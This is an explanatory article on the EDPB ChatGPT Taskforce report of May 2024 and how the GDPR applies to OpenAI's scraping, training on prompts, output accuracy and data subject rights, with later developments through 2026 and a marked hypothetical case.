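# The EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce report of May 2024 on OpenAI's compliance with the GDPR

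## Why the taskforce was set up and what kind of document it produced

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) is a short document in which European privacy regulators explain how they think EU data protection law applies to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities agree on common readings of that law. When the report came out in May 2024, several of those authorities had been investigating OpenAI separately for about a year. The taskforce's purpose was to coordinate their work. Its report gives the views they shared at that point on scraping the web for training data, users' prompts, false statements about people, and requests to see, correct or delete personal data.

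### The GDPR and who enforces it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified from it. This includes publicly available information, such as a name in a news story or a forum post under a real name. The person the data are about is the data subject, who need not have any dealings with the company that holds the data. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT is still a data subject if their name appears in the text that OpenAI trained it on. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and it is responsible for compliance.

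A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR lists six, of which three matter for ChatGPT: the person's consent, necessity for a contract with that person, and the controller's legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows necessary processing without consent unless the person's interests or rights outweigh the controller's interest. The choice of basis matters because people can withdraw consent or object to processing based on legitimate interest, and a contract with users cannot cover people who never signed up.

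The GDPR applies to a company based in San Francisco if it offers a service to people in the EU, but the company's location affects who enforces the law. Each national authority is competent on its own territory, so a company that operates across Europe could face some thirty regulators at once. The GDPR addresses this with the one-stop-shop. If a company has its main establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), that country's authority leads on its cross-border processing. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, the other authorities concerned can object to the draft, and if they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a decision that binds them.

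This procedure is slow, but it produces one result for the whole area. The Board used it for Meta on 13 April 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead authority, had drafted a decision on Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and several other authorities had objected. The Board ruled on whether the final decision had to include a fine, an extra order to bring the processing into compliance, or both (EDPB, 2023). The DPC then had a month to issue its own decision based on that ruling.

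At the same meeting the Board created the ChatGPT taskforce because none of these procedures was available for OpenAI. The Irish law firm William Fry explains in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that the one-stop-shop did not apply because the company had no establishment in the EU. No authority had the lead, so any of them could open a case, use its full powers and reach its own conclusion, as Italy's had just done.

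### The Italian order of March 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted after a data breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information was reported on 20 March 2023, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later, its president issued an emergency order without waiting for the full panel, which ratified it on 8 April.

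Liguori and Foco (2023), two lawyers at the Italian firm Portolano Cavallo, list the Italian authority's four findings in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it collected, what it did with the data. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms. ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, which made the processing inaccurate. OpenAI also had no way of checking users' ages, although its terms restricted the service to people aged 13 and over.

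The Garante's order temporarily limited the processing of data about people in Italy, effective on receipt, and gave OpenAI 20 days to respond. Most of the press called the order a ban, and in practice it differed little from one, since nobody can run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself. It told the news agency AFP that it believed ChatGPT complied with the law, and it described the block as voluntary, according to Khaleej Times' *EU privacy watchdog sets up ChatGPT task force*.

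The two sides moved quickly. OpenAI's managers met the panel by video on 5 April, and within a week the Garante had set out nine measures in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the limitation once OpenAI had complied with seven of them, for which the deadline was 30 April. Between them, the seven required OpenAI to:

- publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trained on their data and what rights they had, and put a link to it in the sign-up process;
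- provide a tool for objecting to the use of data obtained from third parties, and another for users to object to training on their own data if OpenAI relied on legitimate interest;
- provide a tool for getting false personal data in ChatGPT's output corrected or, where the technology did not allow correction, for getting the data erased;
- stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead;
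- ask every user connecting from Italy for their age, and turn away those who declared themselves under 18.

The other two measures required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit, by 31 May, a plan for age verification that would start by the end of September.

Two of these conditions left hard questions open for the taskforce. The Garante ruled out contract as a legal basis for training on users' data, but it did not decide whether legitimate interest would be valid. It left that assessment to OpenAI and, in the press release on the order (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, 2023), reserved the right to check it. It also accepted that OpenAI might be unable to correct what its model generates about a person, although correction is a right under the GDPR.

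ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes the accompanying changes, including an information page for non-users as well as users. The Garante continued its investigation and, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, had concluded by early 2024 that the evidence pointed to breaches of the GDPR. It later imposed a fine, which a court annulled.

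### From one authority to a taskforce

Other regulators soon acted too. Spain's authority asked the EDPB to take up ChatGPT in early April and announced its own preliminary investigation on 13 April, according to Gizmodo's *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force*. France's regulator opened a formal procedure after receiving five complaints. In Germany, the regional authorities compiled a questionnaire for OpenAI to answer by 11 June. They asked whether the company had carried out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing) and how people could exercise their rights, as The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* reported. Poland followed in September, after a complaint by the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik.

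Within about six months, authorities in at least five countries were asking OpenAI overlapping questions under the same articles of the GDPR. Nothing obliged them to reach the same conclusions, so the Spanish authority could have found the service lawful while the Italian authority found it unlawful.

The minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) record that, after the Italian authority gave an update on its case, the members decided to launch a taskforce "to exchange information and to foster cooperation on possible enforcement actions". The Board's secretariat was to gather participants from the authorities interested in joining. William Fry describes the taskforce as comprising every EU authority, but the minutes do not support this. The decision gave the taskforce no investigative or fining powers, which stayed with the national authorities. A source at one of them told Reuters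 that the authorities hoped to align their policies but that this would take time.

The Board gave the taskforce a more specific mandate on 16 January 2024, and at the same meeting asked it to write a public report. The mandate set three tasks:

- exchange information between authorities on their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement activities concerning ChatGPT;
- help them coordinate what they said in public about those activities;
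- "swiftly identify" the issues on which the different enforcement actions needed a common approach.

When the report came out in May 2024, the taskforce's mandate covered only ChatGPT. The Board voted 18 to 12 against extending it to other generative AI tools when the taskforce was about a year old, as Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of 'ChatGPT taskforce'* reported. In February 2025 the Board widened the taskforce's scope to AI enforcement in general, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Statement on Age Assurance and Creates a Task Force* (2025).

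### The move to Ireland

The circumstances that had made the taskforce necessary changed while it was working. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023. On 15 February 2024 it made its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* had explained the change in advance. From that date the one-stop-shop applied and the DPC became OpenAI's lead authority.

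The change did not end the cases already open. The report covers investigations into the period from November 2022 to February 2024, when the controller was the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and the national authorities kept their competence over breaches that had begun and ended in that time. If an infringement continues past the changeover, the taskforce notes in a footnote, they have to transfer it to the lead authority. This rule may be awkward to apply to a language model. OpenAI's failure to inform Italians in March 2023 looks finished, and so does its scraping of a web page in 2021, but the model trained on that page may still be answering questions about the people named on it.

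The transfer drew criticism. ITPro noted that many regard the DPC as slow and too lenient with large technology companies. Its commissioner at the time, Helen Dixon, had warned in 2023 against rushing into bans that "really aren't going to stand up". Olejnik, whose complaint had started the Polish inquiry, questioned how much an Irish office mattered when the American headquarters made the main decisions about the product. This is also a legal point, because under the GDPR the controller is whoever actually decides why and how to use the data, regardless of the terms of service.

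### What the report is, and what it binds

The report opens with background on the investigations, then gives the taskforce's "preliminary views" under five headings: lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accuracy and the rights of data subjects. For lawfulness, the taskforce divides building and running ChatGPT into five stages, because OpenAI may have a valid legal basis for one stage but not another. The stages are collecting training data, filtering the data before use, training, exchanging prompts and answers with users, and further training on the prompts.

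The national investigations were confidential, so the taskforce wrote the report from public information. Regulators had been questioning OpenAI for a year, but the report does not reveal the company's answers. This limits the report's value as evidence about OpenAI.

The report has little legal weight, and the Board took some care to keep it that way. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024), the chair told members on 23 May that the document "will not be an EDPB report", because the Board was mainly providing a platform for authorities to collaborate. One of the taskforce's coordinators added that the preliminary views did not prejudge each authority's analysis in its own investigation. The members then "took note" of the report, decided to publish it, and did so the next day.

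The Board takes a position by voting on a text. On the next agenda item, an opinion on facial recognition at airports, members debated options, chose between them and adopted the text by 16 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Board took no such vote on the ChatGPT report, so William Fry overstates the report's status by calling it the Board's first official document on the GDPR and AI, although the firm correctly adds that it is not formal guidance. The report does not find that OpenAI broke the law, though its wording sometimes comes close, and it does not bind OpenAI or any authority.

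The report still deserves attention because the taskforce described its views as a "common denominator" among the national authorities, as Reuters reported, and those authorities were handling the open cases. A lawyer advising OpenAI in the summer of 2024 could reasonably have read it as a guide to the arguments regulators would make, though not to the decisions they would reach. Where the authorities disagreed, they had reason to say something general or nothing at all, which probably explains some of the report's vagueness on the hardest points.

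The annex contains a questionnaire addressed to the controller, which is five pages long according to Philip Lee, another Irish law firm. Authorities can use it to ask OpenAI which legal basis it relies on, how it informs people, how it secures their data, how long it keeps the data and how it handles requests from people exercising their rights. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, several authorities had already sent the questionnaire to the company.

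The coordinator presented the questionnaire to the Board as a sample, so authorities were free to adapt it or not use it. Regulators that used the same questions could compare OpenAI's answers. The German authorities had drawn up their own questions in April 2023, and with separate lists OpenAI could have given each country a different account of the same system without anyone noticing. William Fry suggested that any business developing or deploying an AI system use the questionnaire as a compliance checklist.

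## Whether OpenAI may scrape the web and train on prompts without consent

The legal basis matters more to OpenAI than any other subject in the questionnaire. A company can rewrite a poor privacy notice in a week, but if it had no legal basis for collecting its training data, every model trained on that data is affected. Consent is impractical for scraping because nobody can ask everyone whose name appears on a public web page. Contract is also ruled out for these people, which leaves legitimate interest. OpenAI relies on that basis for its training data, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

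The taskforce described what OpenAI would have to show to justify its choice of legal basis, but left the decision to the authorities with open cases. The Board took a similar position on AI models in general seven months later. Since October 2026, the EU's governments have wanted to write that basis into the GDPR.

### Why the taskforce separates five stages

The taskforce's five stages also separate two groups of people. Collection (by scraping or reusing datasets compiled by others), filtering and training mostly involve people who have no relationship with OpenAI and may not know it holds data about them. Prompts and answers, and further training on prompts, mostly involve users, who have at least had the chance to read a notice and change a setting. The taskforce sees particular risks in the stages up to and including training because scraping is automated and very large in scale, according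 to *EU’s ChatGPT taskforce provides early insights into navigating AI chatbot’s privacy compliance*. A scraper copies whatever is on the page, including things people wrote for a much smaller audience.

The stages are not independent, though. If OpenAI collected the data unlawfully, that may affect whether it can lawfully run a model trained on them. The taskforce did not address this question, which the Board took up in December 2024.

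### The legitimate interest test

A controller that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test and, as William Fry notes, document the result. The taskforce covers the steps briefly, and the EDPB explained them more fully in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answers questions from the DPC about AI models.

The controller must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated and real rather than speculative. This is easy for OpenAI, because one of the Board's examples of such an interest is developing a conversational agent to assist users.

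The necessity test is harder to meet. The processing has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of pursuing it. The Board tells authorities to look closely at how much personal data the controller uses and whether the amount is proportionate. A large language model needs an enormous amount of text, but it is less clear that it needs all the names in that text. A chatbot that answers questions about European politics needs data on the politicians, but it could probably manage without a private person's complaints about their landlord.

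Finally, the controller weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, including their reasonable expectations. The Board's list of relevant circumstances includes whether the data were public, whether the person has any link with the controller, which website the data came from, what privacy settings it offered, and whether people know that their data are online. For old web pages, most of these favour the person. Someone who posted on a forum in 2012 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post. OpenAI's position improves with time, because people who post publicly in 2026 have presumably heard of ChatGPT. Companies can therefore make scraping more expected by doing more of it, which is a slightly uncomfortable feature of the test.

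### The safeguards that can tip the balance

The taskforce gives safeguards a "special role" because they reduce the effect on people and can shift the balance in the controller's favour. It lists examples in paragraph 17, which 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) quotes. OpenAI could define precise collection criteria, or exclude certain categories of data or whole sources such as public social media profiles. It should also have measures to delete or anonymise scraped personal data "before the training stage".

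William Fry's summary extends that last measure to the period after training as well. This would be much harder for OpenAI, because removing a line's influence from a trained model is more difficult than deleting the line from a dataset.

The taskforce does not say how many of these safeguards OpenAI needs or how well they have to work. Taken literally, the deletion measure would remove all personal data before training, and OpenAI would then need no legal basis for the training. The taskforce presumably has in mind a serious effort to remove the data, even if some remains.

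The taskforce is firmer that OpenAI has to prove its safeguards work, as DailyAI also reported. This may be the most useful thing the taskforce says about scraping, because an authority that doubts OpenAI's filters can ask for the test results instead of having to search the training data for whatever the filters missed.

The Board later made the balancing test stricter, warning in its opinion against treating steps that the GDPR already requires as mitigating measures. These steps include collecting no more data than necessary and excluding health data unless an exception applies. On this view, a health data filter helps OpenAI comply with Article 9 but does not count in its favour in the balancing test, although the taskforce appears to count such filters as safeguards.

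### Health, politics and other special category data

Article 9 GDPR forbids using data on health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and similar matters unless one of its exceptions applies. A controller needs such an exception as well as a legal basis, so legitimate interest alone is not enough. The exception that best fits scraping is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the person has manifestly made public.

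The taskforce accepts that this exception could apply in principle, but it does not treat data as covered just because anyone can read it. According to Philip Lee, the controller has to ascertain whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. A web page often gives no evidence of what the person did. Somebody's diagnosis may be online because a newspaper or an angry ex-partner published it, or because a badly designed privacy setting exposed it.

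The taskforce concedes that a case-by-case examination is "hardly possible" with such large amounts of data. It recommends filtering rather than concluding, as one might expect, that Article 9(2)(e) cannot support scraping on this scale. The Decoder reported that, under this approach, OpenAI should filter out special category data both during collection and afterwards.

Filtering is a sensible engineering answer, but Article 9 contains no exception for sensitive data that a filter missed. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data as a block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's ban unless an exception applies. A strict reading of that ruling would make almost any large scrape of the web unlawful, but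 the taskforce did not go that far.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, Marta Keller wrote under her own name on a public patients' forum in 2014 that she had multiple sclerosis and was struggling at work. Some years later, OpenAI's scraper copied the page.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in building a chatbot, but it would have trouble showing that it needed Keller's name, since a model could learn just as much English from the post without it. When their interests are weighed against each other, OpenAI can point out that anyone could read the forum. Keller can answer that she was writing to other patients, had no connection with OpenAI, and could not have foreseen ChatGPT. Without safeguards, she probably has the stronger argument.

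OpenAI must also satisfy Article 9, which has an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. If Keller chose "visible to everyone" over "members only", OpenAI has a fair argument that the exception covers her illness. If the forum was open by default and she never thought about it, the argument is weak. If her brother wrote the post, the exception does not apply because she took no action. The scraper would collect much the same text in all three cases.

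OpenAI could have kept the post out by excluding patients' forums as a source. A filter that searches for the names of diseases would also catch it. But the filter might miss another post in which Keller mentions only "my infusion on Tuesday" and her manager's reaction to it. OpenAI would then hold her health data without an exception that permits it, however hard it had tried to filter such data out. An authority might well decide that one such post did not justify a penalty, especially if OpenAI had good records of its filter tests.

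### Training on prompts

OpenAI also relies on legitimate interest to train on users' conversations. This "Content", as the taskforce calls it, includes prompts and uploaded files, according to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*. Users can opt out, which Chiara (2025) lists among the changes OpenAI made in the Italian case, along with a written assessment of its legitimate interest.

The taskforce asks for less on training with prompts than on scraping. It wants OpenAI to make sure that users are "clearly and demonstrably informed" about the training, as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. This notice also counts in the balancing test, so if its privacy policy is vague, OpenAI could lose its legal basis as well as breach the transparency rules. The taskforce does not demand that OpenAI switch from an opt-out to consent.

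This is reasonable for users, who know they are using ChatGPT and can stop, but less so for the people they write about. Suppose Keller's manager pastes her sick note into ChatGPT and asks for a tactful reply. The manager has seen the notice and controls the setting. Keller has not seen the notice, does not control the setting, and did not make the health data in the note public, so OpenAI's best arguments in the balancing test do not apply to her.

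### A test without a result

Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI and privacy, was among those who criticised the taskforce for describing the legitimate interest test without applying it to OpenAI. activeMind.legal's *Data protection recommendations of the ChatGPT task force when using LLM* also notes that the taskforce had not conclusively examined the legal basis. DailyAI's short answer on whether companies like OpenAI comply was "maybe, maybe not". The criticism has merit, because the taskforce had spent a year on one company's product and still did not say whether scraping without the paragraph 17 safeguards would fail the legitimate interest test.

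The taskforce could reply that a joint verdict in May 2024 would have prejudged the national investigations, which were still open. Italy's Garante later ruled on OpenAI's legal basis, but a court annulled that decision.

The authorities agreed on little about this subject, which probably mattered too. According to activeMind.legal, the Dutch authority had already suggested that scraping is hard to reconcile with data protection law and that legitimate interest may not be enough. In September 2024 the DPC told the EDPB that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models.

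The taskforce left the question open, which allowed AI companies to carry on as they were. 5 Essex Chambers thought the taskforce had created a way for them to operate within the GDPR. Philip Lee thought the taskforce was more accepting than many had expected, and pointed out that Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral also cited legitimate interest for their models.

### Opinion 28/2024 and what happens after unlawful training

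The DPC put its questions to the Board on 4 September 2024, and the Board adopted its opinion on 17 December. This time the Board took a formal position, though on AI models in general and not on OpenAI. It confirmed that legitimate interest can support both developing and deploying a model, depending on the case. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, write that organisations welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for practical solutions and were only "partway there".

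The opinion goes further than the taskforce on whether a trained model itself contains personal data. In the EDPB's view, a model does not automatically fall outside the GDPR after training just because it consists of numbers. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

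ChatGPT would have trouble passing, since OpenAI acknowledges that answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures.

The answer affects what follows if OpenAI trained a model unlawfully. The Board considers three situations:

- The personal data remain in the model and the same company runs it. Authorities then decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
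- The personal data remain in the model and a different company deploys it. That company should have checked that the developer did not train it unlawfully, looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach.
- The developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. The GDPR does not apply to running the model if this involves no personal data, and the earlier breach should not affect its operation.

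A finding against OpenAI would be a problem for the many businesses that build on its models. The anonymisation rule gives developers a reason to anonymise their models, but also lets them keep models built from unlawfully collected data. Authorities could still punish the collection. Their options include fines and orders to delete the training data or even the model, according to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*.

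The DPC had not asked about Article 9, so the opinion did not solve the problem of sensitive data that filters miss. The Board planned separate guidelines on scraping for generative AI in its 2024–2025 work programme, and its secretariat listed them again in slides from April 2025 (EDPB (2025)).

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a more permissive view of Article 9. It refused a request by the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. After the summary review that emergency proceedings allow, the court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because it had told users about its plans and let them object. The court also held that Article 9 did not automatically block the use of sensitive data about third parties whom Meta had not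 targeted. Those people would first have to ask Meta to remove the data.

That reasoning would fill the gap the taskforce left, and OpenAI would no doubt like other courts to adopt it. But Meta was using posts from its own platforms and could notify its users, whereas OpenAI cannot notify Marta Keller.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of legislative amendments that would settle both problems. A new Article 88c would recognise AI development and operation as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the necessity and balancing steps would remain, and controllers would have to give people an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for special category data that appear incidentally in AI training. Truth on the Market's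 *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported this exception.

On 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published Joint Opinion 2/2026 on the package. According to Agence Europe (2026), they favoured the legitimate interest clause as long as it came with safeguards.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, rejected Article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April. Agence Europe's headline was *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported that language on legitimate interest for AI was back in a draft of 21 May.

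By September the Irish government was chairing the talks, and a draft of its compromise leaked. The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, attacked it on 21 September. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argued that the plan would automatically make any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who had never been customers of an AI company.

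The Council still agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The clause is now Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). But the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies, and noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause.

Whether noyb is right depends on how the clause affects the balancing test. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises it as allowing companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). If the reference to that article means the whole three-step test still applies, the clause mostly confirms what the Board accepted in 2024, and Keller could still argue that her interests come first. noyb thinks the clause decides the balance in the company's favour in advance.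 The wording probably allows both readings, and if so, the courts would have to choose.

noyb is on stronger ground about safeguards. The Council added references to Articles 21 and 24 GDPR, which contain the ordinary right to object and the general duty to implement the rules, but both apply to AI companies already. The ordinary right is also weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's draft, because a controller can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds. Even a stronger right might not help much after training. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it "largely theoretical" by then, since there is no obvious way to take one person's contribution out of a model.

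None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate a common text with the Council. That may be difficult, since Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in October. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, OpenAI has to justify its scraping under the existing Articles 6 and 9.

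## Fairness, transparency, false statements about people, and individual rights

Even with a valid legal basis for using people's data, OpenAI would have to treat those people fairly, tell them what it is doing, keep their data accurate and answer their requests. The taskforce takes clearer positions on these duties than on scraping, mostly by rejecting excuses. It gives much less detail about what OpenAI should do instead, which becomes a problem when people complain.

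### Personal data in prompts

People enter information about their colleagues, patients and former partners into ChatGPT. The taskforce addresses this under the fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a) GDPR, which forbids using personal data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person. It infers that controllers should not "transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects" (quoted by Global Relay).

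OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility through a clause in its terms that makes users answerable for what they type. The taskforce reasons that anyone who opens a chatbot to the public should assume that people will "sooner or later" enter personal data. If those data become part of the model and reach someone else who asks the right question, OpenAI is still responsible and should not argue that its rules prohibited the input.

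In the hypothetical case of Marta Keller, her manager pasted her sick note into ChatGPT. If OpenAI's terms forbade this, OpenAI might be entitled to close the manager's account. But those terms are a contract between OpenAI and the manager, and Keller never agreed to give up any of her rights. Her employer may well have broken the GDPR by sharing the note, but that would not release OpenAI from its own obligations.

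William Fry reads the passage as essentially prohibiting such clauses. That probably goes too far, since asking users to leave other people's data out of their prompts is sensible advice, though OpenAI cannot use it as a defence. The taskforce acknowledged OpenAI's proposed measures to deal with the problem but had not yet examined them, so it did not say what would be enough.

### What OpenAI has to tell people

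The GDPR has separate transparency rules for data that a company gets from the person and data that it gets elsewhere. For data that comes from the person, Article 13 requires the company to inform them when it collects the data. According to the taskforce, this article requires OpenAI to tell users about training on their prompts. OpenAI can do this fairly easily, because every user goes through its own website or app.

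Article 14 covers data collected from sources other than the person, including scraped web pages. It normally requires a company to contact each person within a month and explain who it is, why it wants the data and where it got them. OpenAI would have to do this for everyone named in a large part of the public internet, often without contact details. Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The taskforce thinks this exception could apply to scraping if OpenAI meets all its requirements, according to Hall Booth Smith's *EDPB Task Force Issues Report on ChatGPT Compliance with GDPR*. One requirement is to protect people's rights in other ways, such as by publishing the information, so OpenAI would still need a public notice for non-users like the one the Garante ordered in April 2023.

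Keller's sick note arrived in a prompt, but she did not provide it, so Article 14 presumably applies to her and Article 13 to her manager. OpenAI would then need the exception for her as well.

The Board returned to the subject in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued for public consultation. It accepts that identifying and informing people can be "objectively impossible" when a company scrapes large amounts of data. But it says controllers should not routinely rely on the exception unless they are processing data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. A company selling a chatbot would therefore have to use the details of its own scraping to argue that the exception applies.

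The exception from notifying people seems easiest to justify for the companies that scrape the most. A company that scrapes the websites of 2,000 dentists can probably email them, while a company that copies everything it finds has a much better claim that it cannot contact anyone. Yet the Board is aware that indiscriminate scraping is riskier, because the controller may not know what it has collected.

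### Accuracy and the headlines about it

The taskforce's reasoning on accuracy is narrower than the headlines about it, which were the most dramatic the report received. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* was typical. Varley's (2024) *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* and ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* were similar.

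It starts from the purpose of the processing. Article 5(1)(d) GDPR requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes" for which it uses them. The taskforce accepts that OpenAI processes data to train ChatGPT, and not necessarily to provide facts. The system works with probabilities, so this training leads to a model that may produce biased or invented answers. (People in the field call the invented ones hallucinations.)

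The taskforce holds that the accuracy principle applies both to the data that go into ChatGPT and to the text that comes out, because its answers, including those about individuals, are "likely to be taken as factually accurate by end users" whether or not they are true. The principle applies even though false text is not obviously inaccurate when a system is designed to produce plausible text.

This is convincing when somebody asks ChatGPT who a person is, but less so when they ask for a satirical story about a politician, which nobody should take as fact. The taskforce does not say how to distinguish the two kinds of request.

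The taskforce report says that OpenAI must explain how ChatGPT produces its answers and warn users that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up". These measures help people avoid misreading the output, but "they are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A warning may make readers more careful, but it does not remove the false statement, and the person described may never see either.

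"They" in that sentence refers to OpenAI's transparency measures. The taskforce is saying that warnings cannot replace accuracy measures. It had not tested ChatGPT's answers or assessed everything else OpenAI did to improve them, so "fails to meet" misrepresents a statement about one kind of measure as a verdict on the product. The journalists were nearly right, though, because the taskforce did not identify any other measure that would have been enough. Hall Booth Smith understates the taskforce's position by writing that warnings "may not be sufficient", when the taskforce had no such doubt.

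It is harder to say what would be sufficient. According to Ashurst, the taskforce wants technical measures that prevent or correct inaccurate outputs, but it sets no acceptable error rate. The Board's 2026 draft recommends scraping reliable sources, recording the date of the data and checking them before training. Those steps should reduce errors from bad or outdated pages, but they would do much less to prevent fabricated stories.

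### Technical impossibility

Jeff Watkins, a technology executive whom ITPro interviewed about the report, compared fixing these errors to "playing whack-a-mole with a probability engine". The taskforce would not accept the defence that nobody knows how to guarantee accurate answers. The Decoder quotes it as saying that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

The reasoning comes from Article 25 GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into a system both when they design it and when they run it. A company should not be able to design a product that cannot comply and then use that design as an excuse. The Decoder wrote that this could have far-reaching consequences because it is hard to remove anyone's data from a trained model.

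Read literally, the sentence would make most chatbots unlawful, but the GDPR makes some allowance for what is feasible. Article 14(5)(b) excuses a company from notifying people when that is impossible, and Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps. The sensible reading is that OpenAI can rely on technical limits only where the law allows for them. Which steps are reasonable is still open to dispute.

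### Correction, deletion and the other rights

People can enforce some of these duties themselves. Four of their rights are especially relevant to ChatGPT:

- **Access** (Article 15): to get a copy of the data a company holds about them, and learn where it got the data and who received them.
- **Rectification** (Article 16): to have inaccurate data corrected.
- **Erasure** (Article 17): to have data deleted in certain situations, for example when the company processed them unlawfully.
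- **Objection** (Article 21): to stop processing based on legitimate interest, unless the company has compelling grounds to continue.

The taskforce calls it "imperative" that people can use their rights easily. It notes, without approving or condemning this, that OpenAI suggests erasure instead of rectification when ChatGPT's complexity makes correction unfeasible. It asks OpenAI to keep improving how it handles requests, although people face what Ashurst's summary calls "factual limits" when they try to intervene in such a complex system.

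The change from rectification to erasure matters because the two rights give people different things. A doctor whom ChatGPT describes as struck off probably wants it to say that she is still licensed, and she may lose patients if it says nothing about her. In April 2023 the Garante had accepted erasure as a fallback where correction was technically impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the taskforce's sentence on technical impossibility, unless erasure counts as compliance. Article 5(1)(d) allows a controller to erase or correct inaccurate data, but Article 16 gives the person a right to correction, with no option for the company to delete the data instead.

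### The wrong date of birth

noyb brought this problem to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024, less than four weeks before the taskforce's report came out. Its complaint concerned an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems after he confirmed it. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date when he asked for his birthday, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). He asked OpenAI to correct or delete the date and to disclose the data it held about him.

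OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name only by blocking all information about him. It also invoked freedom of expression, arguing that Schrems is a public figure and that a total block would keep information from the public. noyb answered that technology has to follow the law. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that nobody should use a system to generate data about individuals if it cannot produce accurate and transparent results.

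OpenAI has a good argument against blocking all mention of Schrems. He brought two of the best-known privacy cases in the EU's Court of Justice, and a chatbot that could not mention him would be worse at explaining European law. But this argument does not justify giving a wrong birthday. OpenAI had to choose between a false date and a total block only because it had no narrower tool, and in the taskforce's view, lacking one is not an excuse.

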